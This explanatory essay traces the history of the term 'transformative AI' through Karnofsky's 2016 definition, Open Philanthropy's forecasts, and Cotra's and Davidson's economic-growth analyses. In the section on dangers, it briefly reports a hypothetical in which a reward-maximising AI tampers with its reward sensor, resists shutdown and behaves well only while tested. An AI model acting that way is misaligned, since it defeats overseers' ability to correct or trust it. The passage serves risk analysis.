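Both of Karnofsky's definitions leave open whether transformative AI would be conscious or have emotions. He put such debates aside because they don't bear on AI's potential impact. Bostrom had already allowed for a superintelligence without consciousness, so this was not a big departure from the older terms. A bigger departure was that AI could lack many human abilities and still count, provided that it could bring about major changes in the world. The definitions also don't specify whether the AI would be an agent or a tool, although Karnofsky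 had strongly emphasized that distinction in 2012.

He wanted to include narrow systems because their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence, and because they added to the ways transformative AI might arrive. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone agree that a broad range of systems deserves concern and recommend the term for that reason. But they also see its breadth as a limitation, because people who use it often don't make clear what they consider transformative.

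### Earlier versions of the idea

Karnofsky's definition of "transformative AI" is the earliest of the four that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare. This suggests that later writers treated his post as the starting point, though it doesn't prove that he coined the phrase, which joins two common words. Other writers soon gave the term different meanings. In 2018 Horowitz used it for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence". His definition is based on capability, and it excludes the machines that Karnofsky thought most likely to qualify.

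According to LessWrong's wiki entry, the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group, reused Karnofsky's definition in 2018. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote Allan Dafoe, who led the group, as referring to advanced AI that "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Dafoe's wording leaves out the comparison to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Because it says "could", it also includes AI that hasn't changed anything yet, whereas Karnofsky's Definition #1 requires the change itself.

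The idea of describing advanced AI by its economic role is much older than the term "transformative AI". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point to Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who in 1965 anticipated machines that could substitute for any human function in an organisation. He discussed their abilities and effects in purely economic terms. His description resembles the jobs test, though Karnofsky did not cite him.

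The comparison with the two revolutions has a clearer history, in which Hanson is the main figure. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he modelled two million years of world output and found that three growth modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fitted the data well. In each mode, output grew by a factor of a few hundred, about a hundred times faster than in the mode before. He wrote that this pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days rather than years.

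In his 2008 article, Hanson linked that next mode to AI. Using round numbers, he estimated that the human population had doubled every quarter of a million years under hunting and every 900 years under farming, while the industrial economy doubled about every 15 years. Growth was therefore some 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and 60 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson wrote that after another such jump the economy would take between a week and a month to double. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, which is still far faster than any growth in history. He thought machine intelligence at or above the human level could cause this break with the past, which he expected to be "more dramatic than those brought on by the agricultural and industrial revolutions".

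Hanson's reasons for choosing machine intelligence support the jobs test in Karnofsky's definition, but they cast doubt on the idea that AI could be transformative by making energy cheap or by improving a single area of science. He argued that improving any one small sector could not produce such a jump, because of diminishing returns. In rich countries, energy, farming, mining and transport are each only a small percentage of the economy. Even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which he put at less than 10% of American output. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so he looked for an innovation that could replace or greatly improve human labour.

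Karnofsky could reply that Hanson was explaining a jump in economic growth, while Definition #1 covers any transition of comparable significance. His list of potentially transformative developments included dramatic shifts in geopolitics and cultural values, which might change civilisation without speeding up economic growth. This reply is convincing for surveillance and weapons, but less so for cheap energy, whose importance would presumably be largely economic.

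Bostrom brought Hanson's figures to a wider audience in the first chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He illustrated the changes in pace with the time humanity took to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. This took about a million years in early prehistory and two centuries by 5000 BC. It now takes ninety minutes. He wrote that some people might expect another drastic change in growth "comparable to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution", which is very close to the wording of Definition #1. But he placed little weight on this argument and thought there were stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously.

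Karnofsky knew the book, since his team's 2015 report recommended it and his 2016 post took its definition of superintelligence from the start of the second chapter. He may well have got the comparison from the book too, but his post's footnotes don't credit Bostrom or Hanson with it, and the two revolutions are such obvious examples of huge change that he could have thought of them himself.

Hanson looked for a regular pattern in past transitions and used it to estimate when the next one might come and how fast growth would then be. Karnofsky argued more modestly that two such events in about 10,000 years show that a third is not unprecedented or impossible. He added that each revolution had sped up innovation and growth, and so had arguably made further transitions more likely.

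The best evidence of how Karnofsky arrived at the comparison comes from January 2014, before Bostrom's book. In *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he told Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that he wanted a list of "all the things that could be highly disruptive", and proposed to treat everything on it as both a risk and a possibility. He also said he was looking for opportunities that might turn out like the steam engine, which someone built because it was a good idea and which then had "civilizational consequences". The published text is an edited paraphrase of the recording, so these may not be his exact words.

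So he was already thinking about changes on this scale more than two years before he defined transformative AI. But he mentioned the steam engine in an argument about philanthropy, not AI. He argued that people have a very poor record of foreseeing where civilisation is going, and that donors should often do plainly good things without trying to predict their distant effects.

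## Why a grantmaker wanted this milestone

By May 2016 Karnofsky was committing more senior staff time to AI than to any other Open Philanthropy cause, because of a change that might be decades away. The definition of transformative AI came from his method for ranking causes, and it is easier to understand as a step in that ranking than as a description of a technology.

### From importance to the two revolutions

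Open Philanthropy judged a cause's importance by how many people it affects and how deeply. Nobody can calculate that for a whole cause by listing every outcome and its probability, so in its post on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy used the best plausible case as a rough proxy, meaning the good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals. This suits a funder that expects a few successes to account for most of its results.

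Karnofsky applied the same shortcut to AI. He asked what the highest imaginable impact was, even if unlikely, which led him to the two revolutions. So his definition sets the threshold where a development becomes as important as anything a funder could hope to influence, a point an engineer would have no particular reason to choose.

For causes in US policy, the staff had used a smaller scale, discussing reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A reform worth $300 billion a year would be an enormous success for a foundation, but it would equal about 0.4% of world output in 2016. The industrial revolution, by comparison, eventually raised income per person more than tenfold in the countries that went through it.

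A funder who applied very little political realism could have put migration much closer to AI. Karnofsky noted in *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas* (2014) that some academics had estimated that enough migration from poor to rich countries could create value equal to about half of world output, or tens of trillions of dollars a year. Labour mobility was already on his list of "ambitious longshots". The estimate presumably assumes far more migration than any government would have allowed, but a question about the highest *imaginable* impact leaves open how much political realism to apply.

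Karnofsky compared AI with other possible upheavals, including radical advances in biology, much cheaper energy, new manufacturing methods and worst-case climate change. He thought few of them were much more likely than transformative AI over the next twenty years. Pandemics were the main exception, and the organisation already worked on those. AI stood out because the field was moving fast, a few more breakthroughs might be enough, and nobody could point to a clear obstacle. Rapid progress in AI might also speed up most of the other developments. But he admitted that he had not investigated many of the alternatives to his satisfaction, and he had spent a good part of the previous year on AI.

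### At least 10% by 2036

Almost any cause looks very important in its best case, so ranking causes also required a probability. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's AI programme at the time, restated the forecast in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) as a chance of more than 10% by 2036. He fixed the year so that the staff would not keep saying "twenty years" as time passed.

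Expert surveys gave the forecast some support. Karnofsky relied on the most cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose median and mean dates for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence were 2024 and 2034, both within his twenty-year period. He thought high-level machine intelligence was mostly harder to achieve than transformative AI, so the chance of transformative AI by those dates should have been at least as high. But he suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought. Their dates could also be too early if enthusiasts were more likely to reply, or too late if respondents overlooked how fast the field was growing.

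Trends in computing helped even less. By some estimates, affordable computers could already match the processing power of a human brain, but that is weak evidence of when anyone will know how to program them to do what a brain does.

He put much more weight on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They drew up a list of "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Three more researchers joined them later. They discussed which lines of research might solve each problem.

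How soon AI could do scientific research depends partly on whether intelligence needs many specialised methods or a few general ones. If reading scientific papers, choosing a question and designing an experiment each require a different kind of algorithm, building an AI scientist would take a long series of separate breakthroughs. Progress could come quickly in all of these tasks if one method can learn them. Karnofsky thought that neither neuroscience nor AI research had settled this. Deep learning was evidence for a few general methods, because a single approach had brought large gains in several unrelated fields. In one image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010, before researchers adopted deep learning, to 3.6% in 2015. A trained human's error rate was 5.1%. Similar methods had improved speech recognition and beaten a top professional at Go.

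Karnofsky saw a real possibility that one to three more advances as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI. The advisers' list of problems was not obviously long, many of them might share solutions, and none clearly called for decades of trial and error. Together, the group's views implied a probability of 10% or more.

Outsiders could not check this evidence. The advisers were Karnofsky's close friends and fairly early in their careers, and the list of problems was unpublished. He acknowledged all this and did not expect the post to persuade many readers. For his companion post, Karnofsky and his colleagues also sought out likely critics, and spoke to 25 of the 35 AI researchers they approached. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of the researchers they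 did speak to had given the risks little thought. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* that philanthropy involves a large number of judgement calls, and this forecast was one of them.

Karnofsky's 10% estimate for AI was still more than a guess. He had long rejected arguments known as Pascal's Mugging, in which someone promises a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of getting it seems worth paying for. In Open Philanthropy's account of how his views had changed, he recalled thinking that many of MIRI's supporters argued this way. But a 10% chance is not minuscule, and Karnofsky believed he could tell it apart from 5%. For comparison, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years at no more than 5%. He also said he would have given AI a lower figure if, for example, the list of open problems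 had been longer and more varied, or his advisers' estimates had been lower.

Nothing since then has proved the 10% forecast right or wrong, and such a forecast is hard to refute whatever happens. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 annual letter, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. That is evidence that 10% was not too high, but it doesn't show the right figure.

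### The arithmetic of a 10% chance

Karnofsky thought the stakes were high enough to justify betting on a 10% chance, but he didn't quantify them, so the figures in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose a policy reform would be worth $300 billion a year, and a good transition to transformative AI would be worth $30 trillion a year more than a bad one. If the chance that the transition comes within twenty years is 10%, as Karnofsky estimated, the expected stakes are 0.1 × $30 trillion = $3 trillion a year, ten times the value of the reform. If the chance is 1%, his more cautious minimum, they are $300 billion a year, the same as the value of the reform.

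The calculation leaves out a grant's chance of success. If a grant for the reform has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing it about, its expected value is $300 million a year. Assuming a 10% chance that the transition arrives in time, a grant for AI safety would match that if it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning a bad transition into a good one. But if that 1 in 10,000 chance were 1 in a million, the AI safety grant's expected value would fall to $3 million.

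| Chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Chance that the AI grant makes the difference | Expected value of the AI grant, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | $300 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | $30 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $3 million |

Karnofsky had investigated how likely transformative AI was to come soon, but nobody had a comparable way to estimate whether a grant made in 2016 would affect the outcome. In this example, the second uncertainty matters more. He called tractability his biggest reservation about the cause and said that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile".

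The example also ignores any value the grant would have if transformative AI arrived after 2036. Someone who expects early research to stay useful for much longer should apply a smaller discount.

### Why twenty years counts as soon

Karnofsky thought that a philanthropist should treat something with a 10% chance of happening within twenty years as urgent, though few companies or governments would. His reason was that philanthropy often works by helping new fields and institutions grow, which is slow. A student who started a doctorate in 2017 with a grant from the funder might finish in 2022 and lead a research group by 2030, only six years before the date in the forecast.

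Dewey said transformative AI might arrive as a surprise, when few people had spent their careers on the problem, or after researchers and policy experts had worked on it for years and criticised one another's ideas. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second case, so the funder planned to build the research and policy fields early.

The twenty-year window also made the cause look more tractable. Karnofsky had previously given significant weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI that current technical work would be irrelevant. That argument is less convincing if the technology may be only twenty years away. Conversations about open technical problems had also persuaded him that some of this work was worth doing however long transformative AI took. He still thought it could quite plausibly be more than a century away. If he had thought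 the chance of it arriving by 2036 was negligible, he would have kept AI as a focus area but given it less priority.

In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Ajeya Cotra explained in more detail how the arrival date of transformative AI would affect Open Philanthropy's spending. She said the threshold that mattered most to the organisation was a probability in the tens of percent that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. If the probability was that high, Open Philanthropy would spend more on AI relative to other threats to humanity's survival, and more on such threats relative to its other causes. Filan asked what would change if she could see how transformative AI might arrive in 40 to 80 years but not how it might arrive sooner.

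| | Plausible within 10 to 20 years | Plausible only in 40 to 80 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People to reach | Today's machine learning researchers and doctoral students | People whose children might become AI researchers |
| Kind of work | Research, advocacy and strategy built on specific expectations | Work with high school students, slow efforts to influence political parties, broad education in rationality and effective altruism |
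| Focus on AI | Strong, with a fair chance of knowing which institutions and designs will matter | Much weaker, with fewer requests specific to AI |

The date therefore affects the type of grant as well as the size of the budget. A fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning is a good choice in the first column but a poor one in the second, where its recipients would be near or past retirement when the technology arrived. Cotra added that the organisation cared more about the chance of an early arrival than that of a very late one.

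She also said that a good case for short timelines helped persuade people to join the effort. This warrants some caution, because it gave the staff an incentive to find such a case convincing. They had also been acting on the assumption of a 10% chance before she wrote her report.

Dewey used the forecast in choosing grants. In 2017 he said that a major criterion was whether the work would be useful "if AGI were developed within the next 20 years or so". Earlier in the same talk he had introduced transformative AI as the programme's basic concept, but he stated this criterion with the older term, AGI, which is defined by capability.

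### Several routes to one milestone

Karnofsky wrote that his forecast depended partly on the large number of possible paths to transformative AI, not all of which require a machine to reproduce most of what human brains do. Each additional path raises the overall chance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that within twenty years there is a 5% chance of transformative AI through very general systems, a 4% chance through systems that only do science, and a 2% chance through surveillance or weapons. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98), or 10.6%, more than twice the chance of the most likely path.

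The paths are probably not independent, since the same breakthroughs or disappointments could affect all of them. In the extreme case where the less likely paths succeed only if the general one does, the total probability is just 5%. Most of Karnofsky's published evidence concerns the general path. The survey was about machines that could do most human professions, and the advisers discussed AI that would match people in a large number of fields. So the narrower paths gave him a reason to think 10% was cautious, but he offered little evidence about how likely they were.

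One objection is that forecasters can justify a high probability just by defining the milestone broadly enough. A forecaster who predicts only that AI will have "major effects" can be nearly certain of being right, but has told a funder almost nothing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found all four of the definitions they compared somewhat ambiguous, which makes it easier to broaden the milestone without noticing.

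Karnofsky's definition guards against this by requiring a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, though many kinds of machine could bring it about. Adding another path to that change raises its probability without lowering the size required. But AI could pass the jobs test in his longer definition, which he used for the forecast, without changing anything. This would not matter much if people adopted such machines widely, as he expected.

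A more serious problem is that a huge change may give a funder nothing to do. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go better in a way that would still matter today. It is hard to think of anything. The same is true of people who worked on the early steam engine or on electricity. Garfinkel argued that someone who cares about the long-term future should look for leverage, meaning a chance to influence something that could go either way and whose result will last.

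This objection applies to every path to transformative AI, so adding more paths does not answer it. Karnofsky partly answered it when he wrote that he could think of nothing else as likely to be so transformative in that period that also had such a large gap between its best and worst imaginable outcomes. That gap is closer to what Garfinkel was asking for, but it is not in the definition. AI that set off a new industrial revolution would be transformative even if nobody could have changed the result. In his 2014 post on US policy, Karnofsky had made this concern part of importance itself, so a terrible problem could still score low if no change in the law seemed likely to do much about it. The 2016 definition covers only the size of the change, so a funder has to ask separately whether anyone can steer it.

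Garfinkel still ranked AI well ahead of most other causes. He saw plausible ways for work on AI safety and governance to have lasting effects, and guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world were doing that work with the very long term in mind. He objected to concluding that AI is worth funding just because it could be as big as the industrial revolution, and I think his objection succeeds.

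### High stakes, several dangers

A milestone based on the size of a change also doesn't specify what might go wrong. Karnofsky was most concerned about misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that AI would speed up the development of a very powerful technology and authoritarians or terrorists would get hold of it. Accidents meant that a capable system would pursue a goal its designers had specified badly. He gave the example of a system that learns by maximising a reward signal. If it became good enough at learning, it might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then try to stop anyone from switching it off. It could behave well in tests and do this only after release.

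He thought that only some kinds of transformative AI could plausibly cause a globally catastrophic accident. A system that designs experiments for human scientists could transform medicine without being in a position to take control of anything. It might still greatly increase the danger of misuse if some of those experiments led to new weapons. His rough impression in 2016 was that catastrophic accidents were not very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take, but might still be likely enough to matter a great deal.

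In the illustrative figures above, the chance of transformative AI by any path is 10.6%, but the chance that it comes through very general systems is 5%. If catastrophic accidents are possible only on that path, a funder should use the 5% figure when estimating the value of a grant to prevent them. The overall probability is suited to deciding whether to have an AI programme at all, but it is too high for evaluating many of the individual grants within it.

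Karnofsky also worried about job losses and inequality, but he was less inclined to work on them because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. On the whole he expected AI to do good. Open Philanthropy followed the same thinking when it renamed its AI programme in 2025. It explained that, because its AI grants mainly aimed to reduce risks, some people had wrongly concluded that it opposed AI development in general. Most of the money would still go towards preventing catastrophes, but the staff also wanted to support work on AI's largest possible benefits.

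Cotra's account of the term's origin fits this. She told Filan that the staff had wanted to refer to whatever could make progress in AI "really intensely good or intensely bad" without getting drawn into other debates, such as whether advanced AI would be a single unified program or something more spread out, like the industrial revolution. People also tended to ask what would follow if the AI had no feelings or could not love. Karnofsky explicitly set aside the question of feelings in his 2016 post, which supports that part of her account. The main evidence for the debate about unified programs is her own recollection five years later.

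Filan suggested that such a definition might be too vague to work with, because it says so little about what the program is or does. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback. She said the definition was good for communicating what the organisation cared about, but when the staff discussed strategy they usually had something more specific in mind, such as one deep learning model, or a group of similar ones, that automated enough tasks to speed up economic growth dramatically.

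## Defining the change by economic growth

Karnofsky's 2016 definition left readers to judge whether a transition was "comparable" to the industrial revolution. Between 2017 and 2021, his colleagues quantified the comparison. Muehlhauser charted how much changed during the industrial revolution, Cotra converted the analogy into a rate of economic growth, and Davidson checked whether economists had good reason to think that rate was impossible.

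### Six measures of welfare and power

Muehlhauser published his note on the term on 1 June 2019. Readers kept confusing transformative AI with the much smaller "fourth industrial revolution", so he tried to show them how big the first industrial revolution was. Most of the note is a single chart of six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history. He didn't argue in the note that AI would cause a change on that scale, and he called Open Philanthropy's view that it might do so within decades "very contentious".

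The chart came from a longer 2017 study, Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* He looked for measures with usable estimates going back to 1000 BCE, and chose life expectancy, income per person, energy use per person, military power, and the shares of people living in extreme poverty and in democracies. He included military power, an odd measure of welfare, as a proxy for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs around the world within hours can also fly people and goods. The study grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy, but he posted it as a personal project because checking it to the funder's standards would have taken too long.

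The trends in all six measures change sharply soon after 1800. Before then, global average life expectancy had probably changed by no more than about five years, and by 2000 it had risen by about 36. Yearly income per person, in 1990 prices, had stayed between roughly $90 and $200 since ancient times, then reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. The Black Death killed almost a tenth of the world's population by Muehlhauser's estimate, yet it didn't permanently change any of the trends.

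His example of a development that falls short is a universal cure for cancer. It would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States and less elsewhere, under a tenth of the gain since the industrial revolution. An AI that only cured cancer would be wonderful but not transformative in Open Philanthropy's sense.

The data are weaker than they look on the chart. Muehlhauser found no long-run figures for happiness or the quality of social life, and his figures for energy and military power cover only the most developed parts of East and West. He also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the bend, but admitted that this was "quite plausibly wrong". The cause hardly mattered for his purpose, which was to show the size of the change. It matters more for Karnofsky's definition, which requires AI to set off the transition.

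A chart with six lines is also hard to use as a test. If AI multiplied the world's income by ten while democracy disappeared, some lines would rise sharply and another would collapse, and Muehlhauser offered no rule for combining them. He thought a global authoritarian government could by itself bend the curves enough to count as a transformative change for the worse.

### Locked in by 1810

In a footnote to the 2019 note, Muehlhauser wrote that the staff saw a decent chance that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" its full impact within a few decades, though they didn't necessarily expect that impact to arrive by then. He suggested that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later. On this view, a forecaster should look for the date when the impact is locked in rather than the date when it fully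 arrives.

The income figures in his earlier study show how much later the growth came. World income per person was no more than about $200 in 1800 and only $300 in 1850. Less than 2% of the rise between 1800 and 2000 had therefore happened by 1850, forty years after the outcome may have been settled.

It makes sense for a funder to care about this date, because money spent after the outcome is fixed can't change it. But the footnote is about the size of the impact. People in 1810 might have been unable to stop industrialisation but still able to influence how factories treated their workers, so a funder could have plenty of useful work to support even after a transition is locked in.

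Lock-in is also very hard to observe, even with two centuries of hindsight. A historian who wanted to know whether the industrial revolution was inevitable by 1810 would have to know what would have happened after a different war or a worse run of harvests. In his 2017 study, Muehlhauser noted that historians disagree about which combination of causes produced the industrial revolution. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in the ancient world, and no industrial revolution followed. The arrival of a crucial invention therefore does not show that its eventual effects are guaranteed.

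### Ten times faster growth

In Bio Anchors, her 2020 draft report, Cotra replaced the six measures with one, growth in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. She started from the idea of software that would change the course of history at least as deeply as industrialisation did. GWP grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold increase. By analogy, she defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. It was growing by 2–3% a year, so the new rate would be 20–30%.

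Doubling times make these percentages easier to picture. An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its original size after *t* years, so it doubles when (1 + *g*)^*t* = 2, or *t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

| | Growth per year | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1700 | 0.1% | about 690 years |
| After 1850 | 1% | 70 years |
| When Cotra wrote | 2% | 35 years |
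| | 3% | 23 years |
| With transformative AI | 20% | 3.8 years |
| | 30% | 2.6 years |

Under Cotra's standard, if developers produce transformative AI in some year and people use it wherever it is profitable, the world economy should more than double within the next four years. Growth of 20% a year would make it 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07 times as large in that time. She called this a very extreme standard and noted that most economists considered even 6% annual growth implausible this century.

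Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, described a world of explosive growth in which people would see about ten years of ordinary economic and technological progress every year. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity to their factories and homes. At ten times the speed, this would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 around 3.5 billion people had smartphones. At the faster rate, that change would have taken about four years.

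The factor of ten depends on which periods one compares. Today's growth of 3% is thirty times the rate before 1700, and another thirtyfold acceleration would mean growth of 90% a year. Using Hanson's estimate that growth sped up sixtyfold between farming and industry would make the threshold even higher. Using the increase in percentage points instead of the ratio would make it much lower. Growth rose by 0.9 points between Cotra's two periods, and adding that to 3% gives 3.9%. The economy would then double in 18 years instead of 23, which hardly anyone would call a second industrial revolution. Cotra's choice of a ratio is reasonable, and her factor is at the low end of what the history could support.

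When she shared the report in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*, she wrote that many of its figures were still changing and might contain errors. She also asked readers not to spread its main graphics on social media, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

### The case for a single number

Economists have published estimates of world output for the distant past and add new ones every year, so a growth threshold can apply to 1400, 1900 and 2040. Karnofsky's longer definition depends on which technology people "widely credit" with a transition, and they might argue about that for decades.

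Cotra's threshold also excludes electricity, the computer and existing software, because growth only doubled or tripled between the late nineteenth century and today. The analogy with the industrial revolution doesn't exclude them on its own. By the figures in Muehlhauser's study, income per person rose more than ninefold in the twentieth century but only three- or fourfold in the nineteenth, so someone could argue that electricity or the computer has already changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

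Perhaps the biggest advantage of a growth rate is that it gives outsiders a definite claim to challenge. Economists have spent decades building models of what makes output grow, and they can use those models to argue about a claim of 30% growth, but not about "a qualitatively different future". One economist, Korinek, did so in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of a draft of Davidson's report. He began by asking "growth in what?", because he thought AI could take off while measured human output stagnated. Cotra had allowed for something similar in a footnote, accepting that AI could be transformative without growth following her figures exactly.

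### Used wherever it would pay

Under Cotra's definition, the software has to make growth ten times faster, assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. Summaries often leave out this assumption. Because of it, her date for transformative AI is the date when such software becomes available, even if laws or habits keep most businesses from using it for years. Without it, a forecaster would have to predict both what researchers will invent and how quickly hospitals, courts and governments will adopt it, a process that took seventy years for electricity.

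The word "profitable" makes the definition depend on cost, which can make Cotra's test stricter than Karnofsky's. Software that cost the same as human workers would pass his jobs test but might produce much less than tenfold growth.

It is less clear how to treat the law. Suppose a country fines any hospital that uses diagnostic software, which makes the software unprofitable there. If existing laws count, a government can stop a program from being transformative by restricting it. If they don't, economists have to estimate how fast the economy would grow without those laws.

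The condition also makes the definition harder to test against published statistics. If growth reaches 25% a year and software is clearly responsible, transformative AI has arrived. But growth of 3% doesn't rule it out, because the software might exist and be held back by regulations.

To forecast the date, Cotra needed something more concrete than a growth rate. As a proxy, she estimated when a developer could afford the computation to train a single model that would bring about the transition once many copies were at work across the economy. This resembles how companies already build AI, and computation is much easier to measure than progress in algorithms. She told Filan that transformative AI might arrive sooner, if several specialised models together did the job before any one model could, or later, if developers lacked suitable data or training environments. *Biological Anchors*, a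 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains that she thought a collection of interacting systems might be more likely than one giant model. She first used the single model as an upper bound, then found reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and settled on it as a central estimate.

The growth figure had little effect on the forecast. Cotra estimated the computation needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain. She told Filan that a "virtual human", able to do remote work about as well and as cheaply as a person, would be enough to transform the economy, and probably slightly more than enough. In a 2022 guide to the report, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, suspected that she would have used the same comparisons even if she had defined transformative AI somewhat differently. So the forecast was mostly about a capability, and Cotra linked it to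 growth by judging that software with that capability would speed up the economy tenfold. If economists could show that 30% growth was impossible, that judgment would be wrong.

### Whether economics rules it out

Karnofsky prompted Davidson to investigate because Cotra's draft gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100, which seemed very high for such an extraordinary claim. Open Philanthropy also wanted to know how large AI's impact might be and how soon it might come, because both affected how much it should spend on the risks. Davidson asked whether economics gives strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100. If it did, growth above 30% a year, which he called "explosive growth", could be ruled out this century, and Cotra's probabilities had to be far too high.

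Past growth supports two opposite forecasts. In the richest countries, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. But over 10,000 years, the world economy's growth has accelerated. It first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a simple curve to those data, and it goes to infinity in 2047. That can't happen, but it shows how strong the acceleration has been. Davidson gave the recent trend more weight for the near future and the long-run trend more weight for the distant future.

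He then looked for a mechanism behind the long acceleration. Many economists explain it by a feedback loop between ideas and people. A better farming method feeds more people, some of whom have further ideas, so each doubling of the population takes less time than the one before. Around 1880 the loop broke, because people in richer countries started having fewer children as their incomes rose. Growth then stopped accelerating, as the theory implies. If AI systems could come up with ideas as well as people do, the loop could start again, with the extra income paying for more AI systems instead of more children.

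A standard model of the economy leads to a similar result. Suppose output equals *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *A* is the level of technology, *K* the stock of machines and *L* the number of workers. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. In Davidson's example, the first billion new laptops help a great deal, but after ten billion there is nobody left to use more. If companies can also build AI workers, they can double *K* and *L* together, which doubles output. If some of those AI workers also improve *A* through research, output more than doubles. The economy then has more to invest in the next round, and growth keeps speeding up.

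Both arguments require AI that can replace people in nearly all the work that matters, including research, starting companies and running factories. A few tasks that still needed people could prevent the expected growth. If AI made nine tenths of the work of developing a new drug instantaneous and people did the rest at their usual pace, development would be only ten times faster, however capable the AI became.

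Some of the evidence for the feedback loop is weak. Estimates of world output before modern times are very uncertain, and Davidson acknowledged that most papers on long-run growth explain the industrial revolution by a one-off change in how economies worked, which would give less reason to expect another acceleration. He supported the loop with a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions long isolated from one another. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be chance, but bigger regions may have had other advantages.

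Korinek preferred the one-off explanation. He compared extrapolating economic growth to extrapolating the size of animals. Life stayed single-celled for billions of years, then its maximum size grew faster and faster until the dinosaurs. Someone continuing that curve would have predicted creatures tall enough to touch the Moon. He still agreed that economists should take accelerating growth seriously over periods that matter to people. But he thought growth data could not be used to predict when transformative AI would arrive, because the models imply an explosion only once machines can replace workers, and he saw no clear sign in the data of a gradual trend towards that.

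Surveyed economists were much more sceptical. In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert was at least 90% confident that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the experts were shown data only from the twentieth century, and the survey did not mention advanced AI or cover outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. Their answers are good evidence that economists expected no explosion in growth on existing trends, but a poor guide to what those economists would expect if machines could do nearly every job.

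Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain", with a probability of at least 10%. He also gave a probability of at least 25% to growth slowing so much that the economy takes about 50 years to double, because population growth is falling and new ideas are getting harder to find. He had set out to check whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss Cotra's forecast, and it gave no strong reason to either dismiss or accept it.

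Davidson's 10% seems hard to reconcile with Cotra's 80%. He reached it by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI would arrive early enough by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth would then follow. Both figures are minimums, and he gave early human-level AI a lower probability than Cotra did. But the second factor matters for the definition, because if human-level AI might well fail to produce 30% growth, a forecast of when developers will build it is not a forecast of transformative AI in the growth sense. Davidson described Cotra's 80% in one place as her probability of "human-level AI" and in another as her probability of AI that drives 20–30% growth.

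### A change that happens, is locked in, or would happen

By 2021, Open Philanthropy's staff had described three different events as the arrival of transformative AI.

| Version | What must be true on the date | When people could tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, 2016 (Definition #1) | AI has set off a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Once the transition is well advanced |
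| Muehlhauser, 2019 | Developments in AI have more or less guaranteed such a transition | Perhaps never with confidence |
| Cotra, 2020 | Software exists that would make growth ten times faster if people used it wherever it paid | When experts agree on what the software could do, or when growth takes off |

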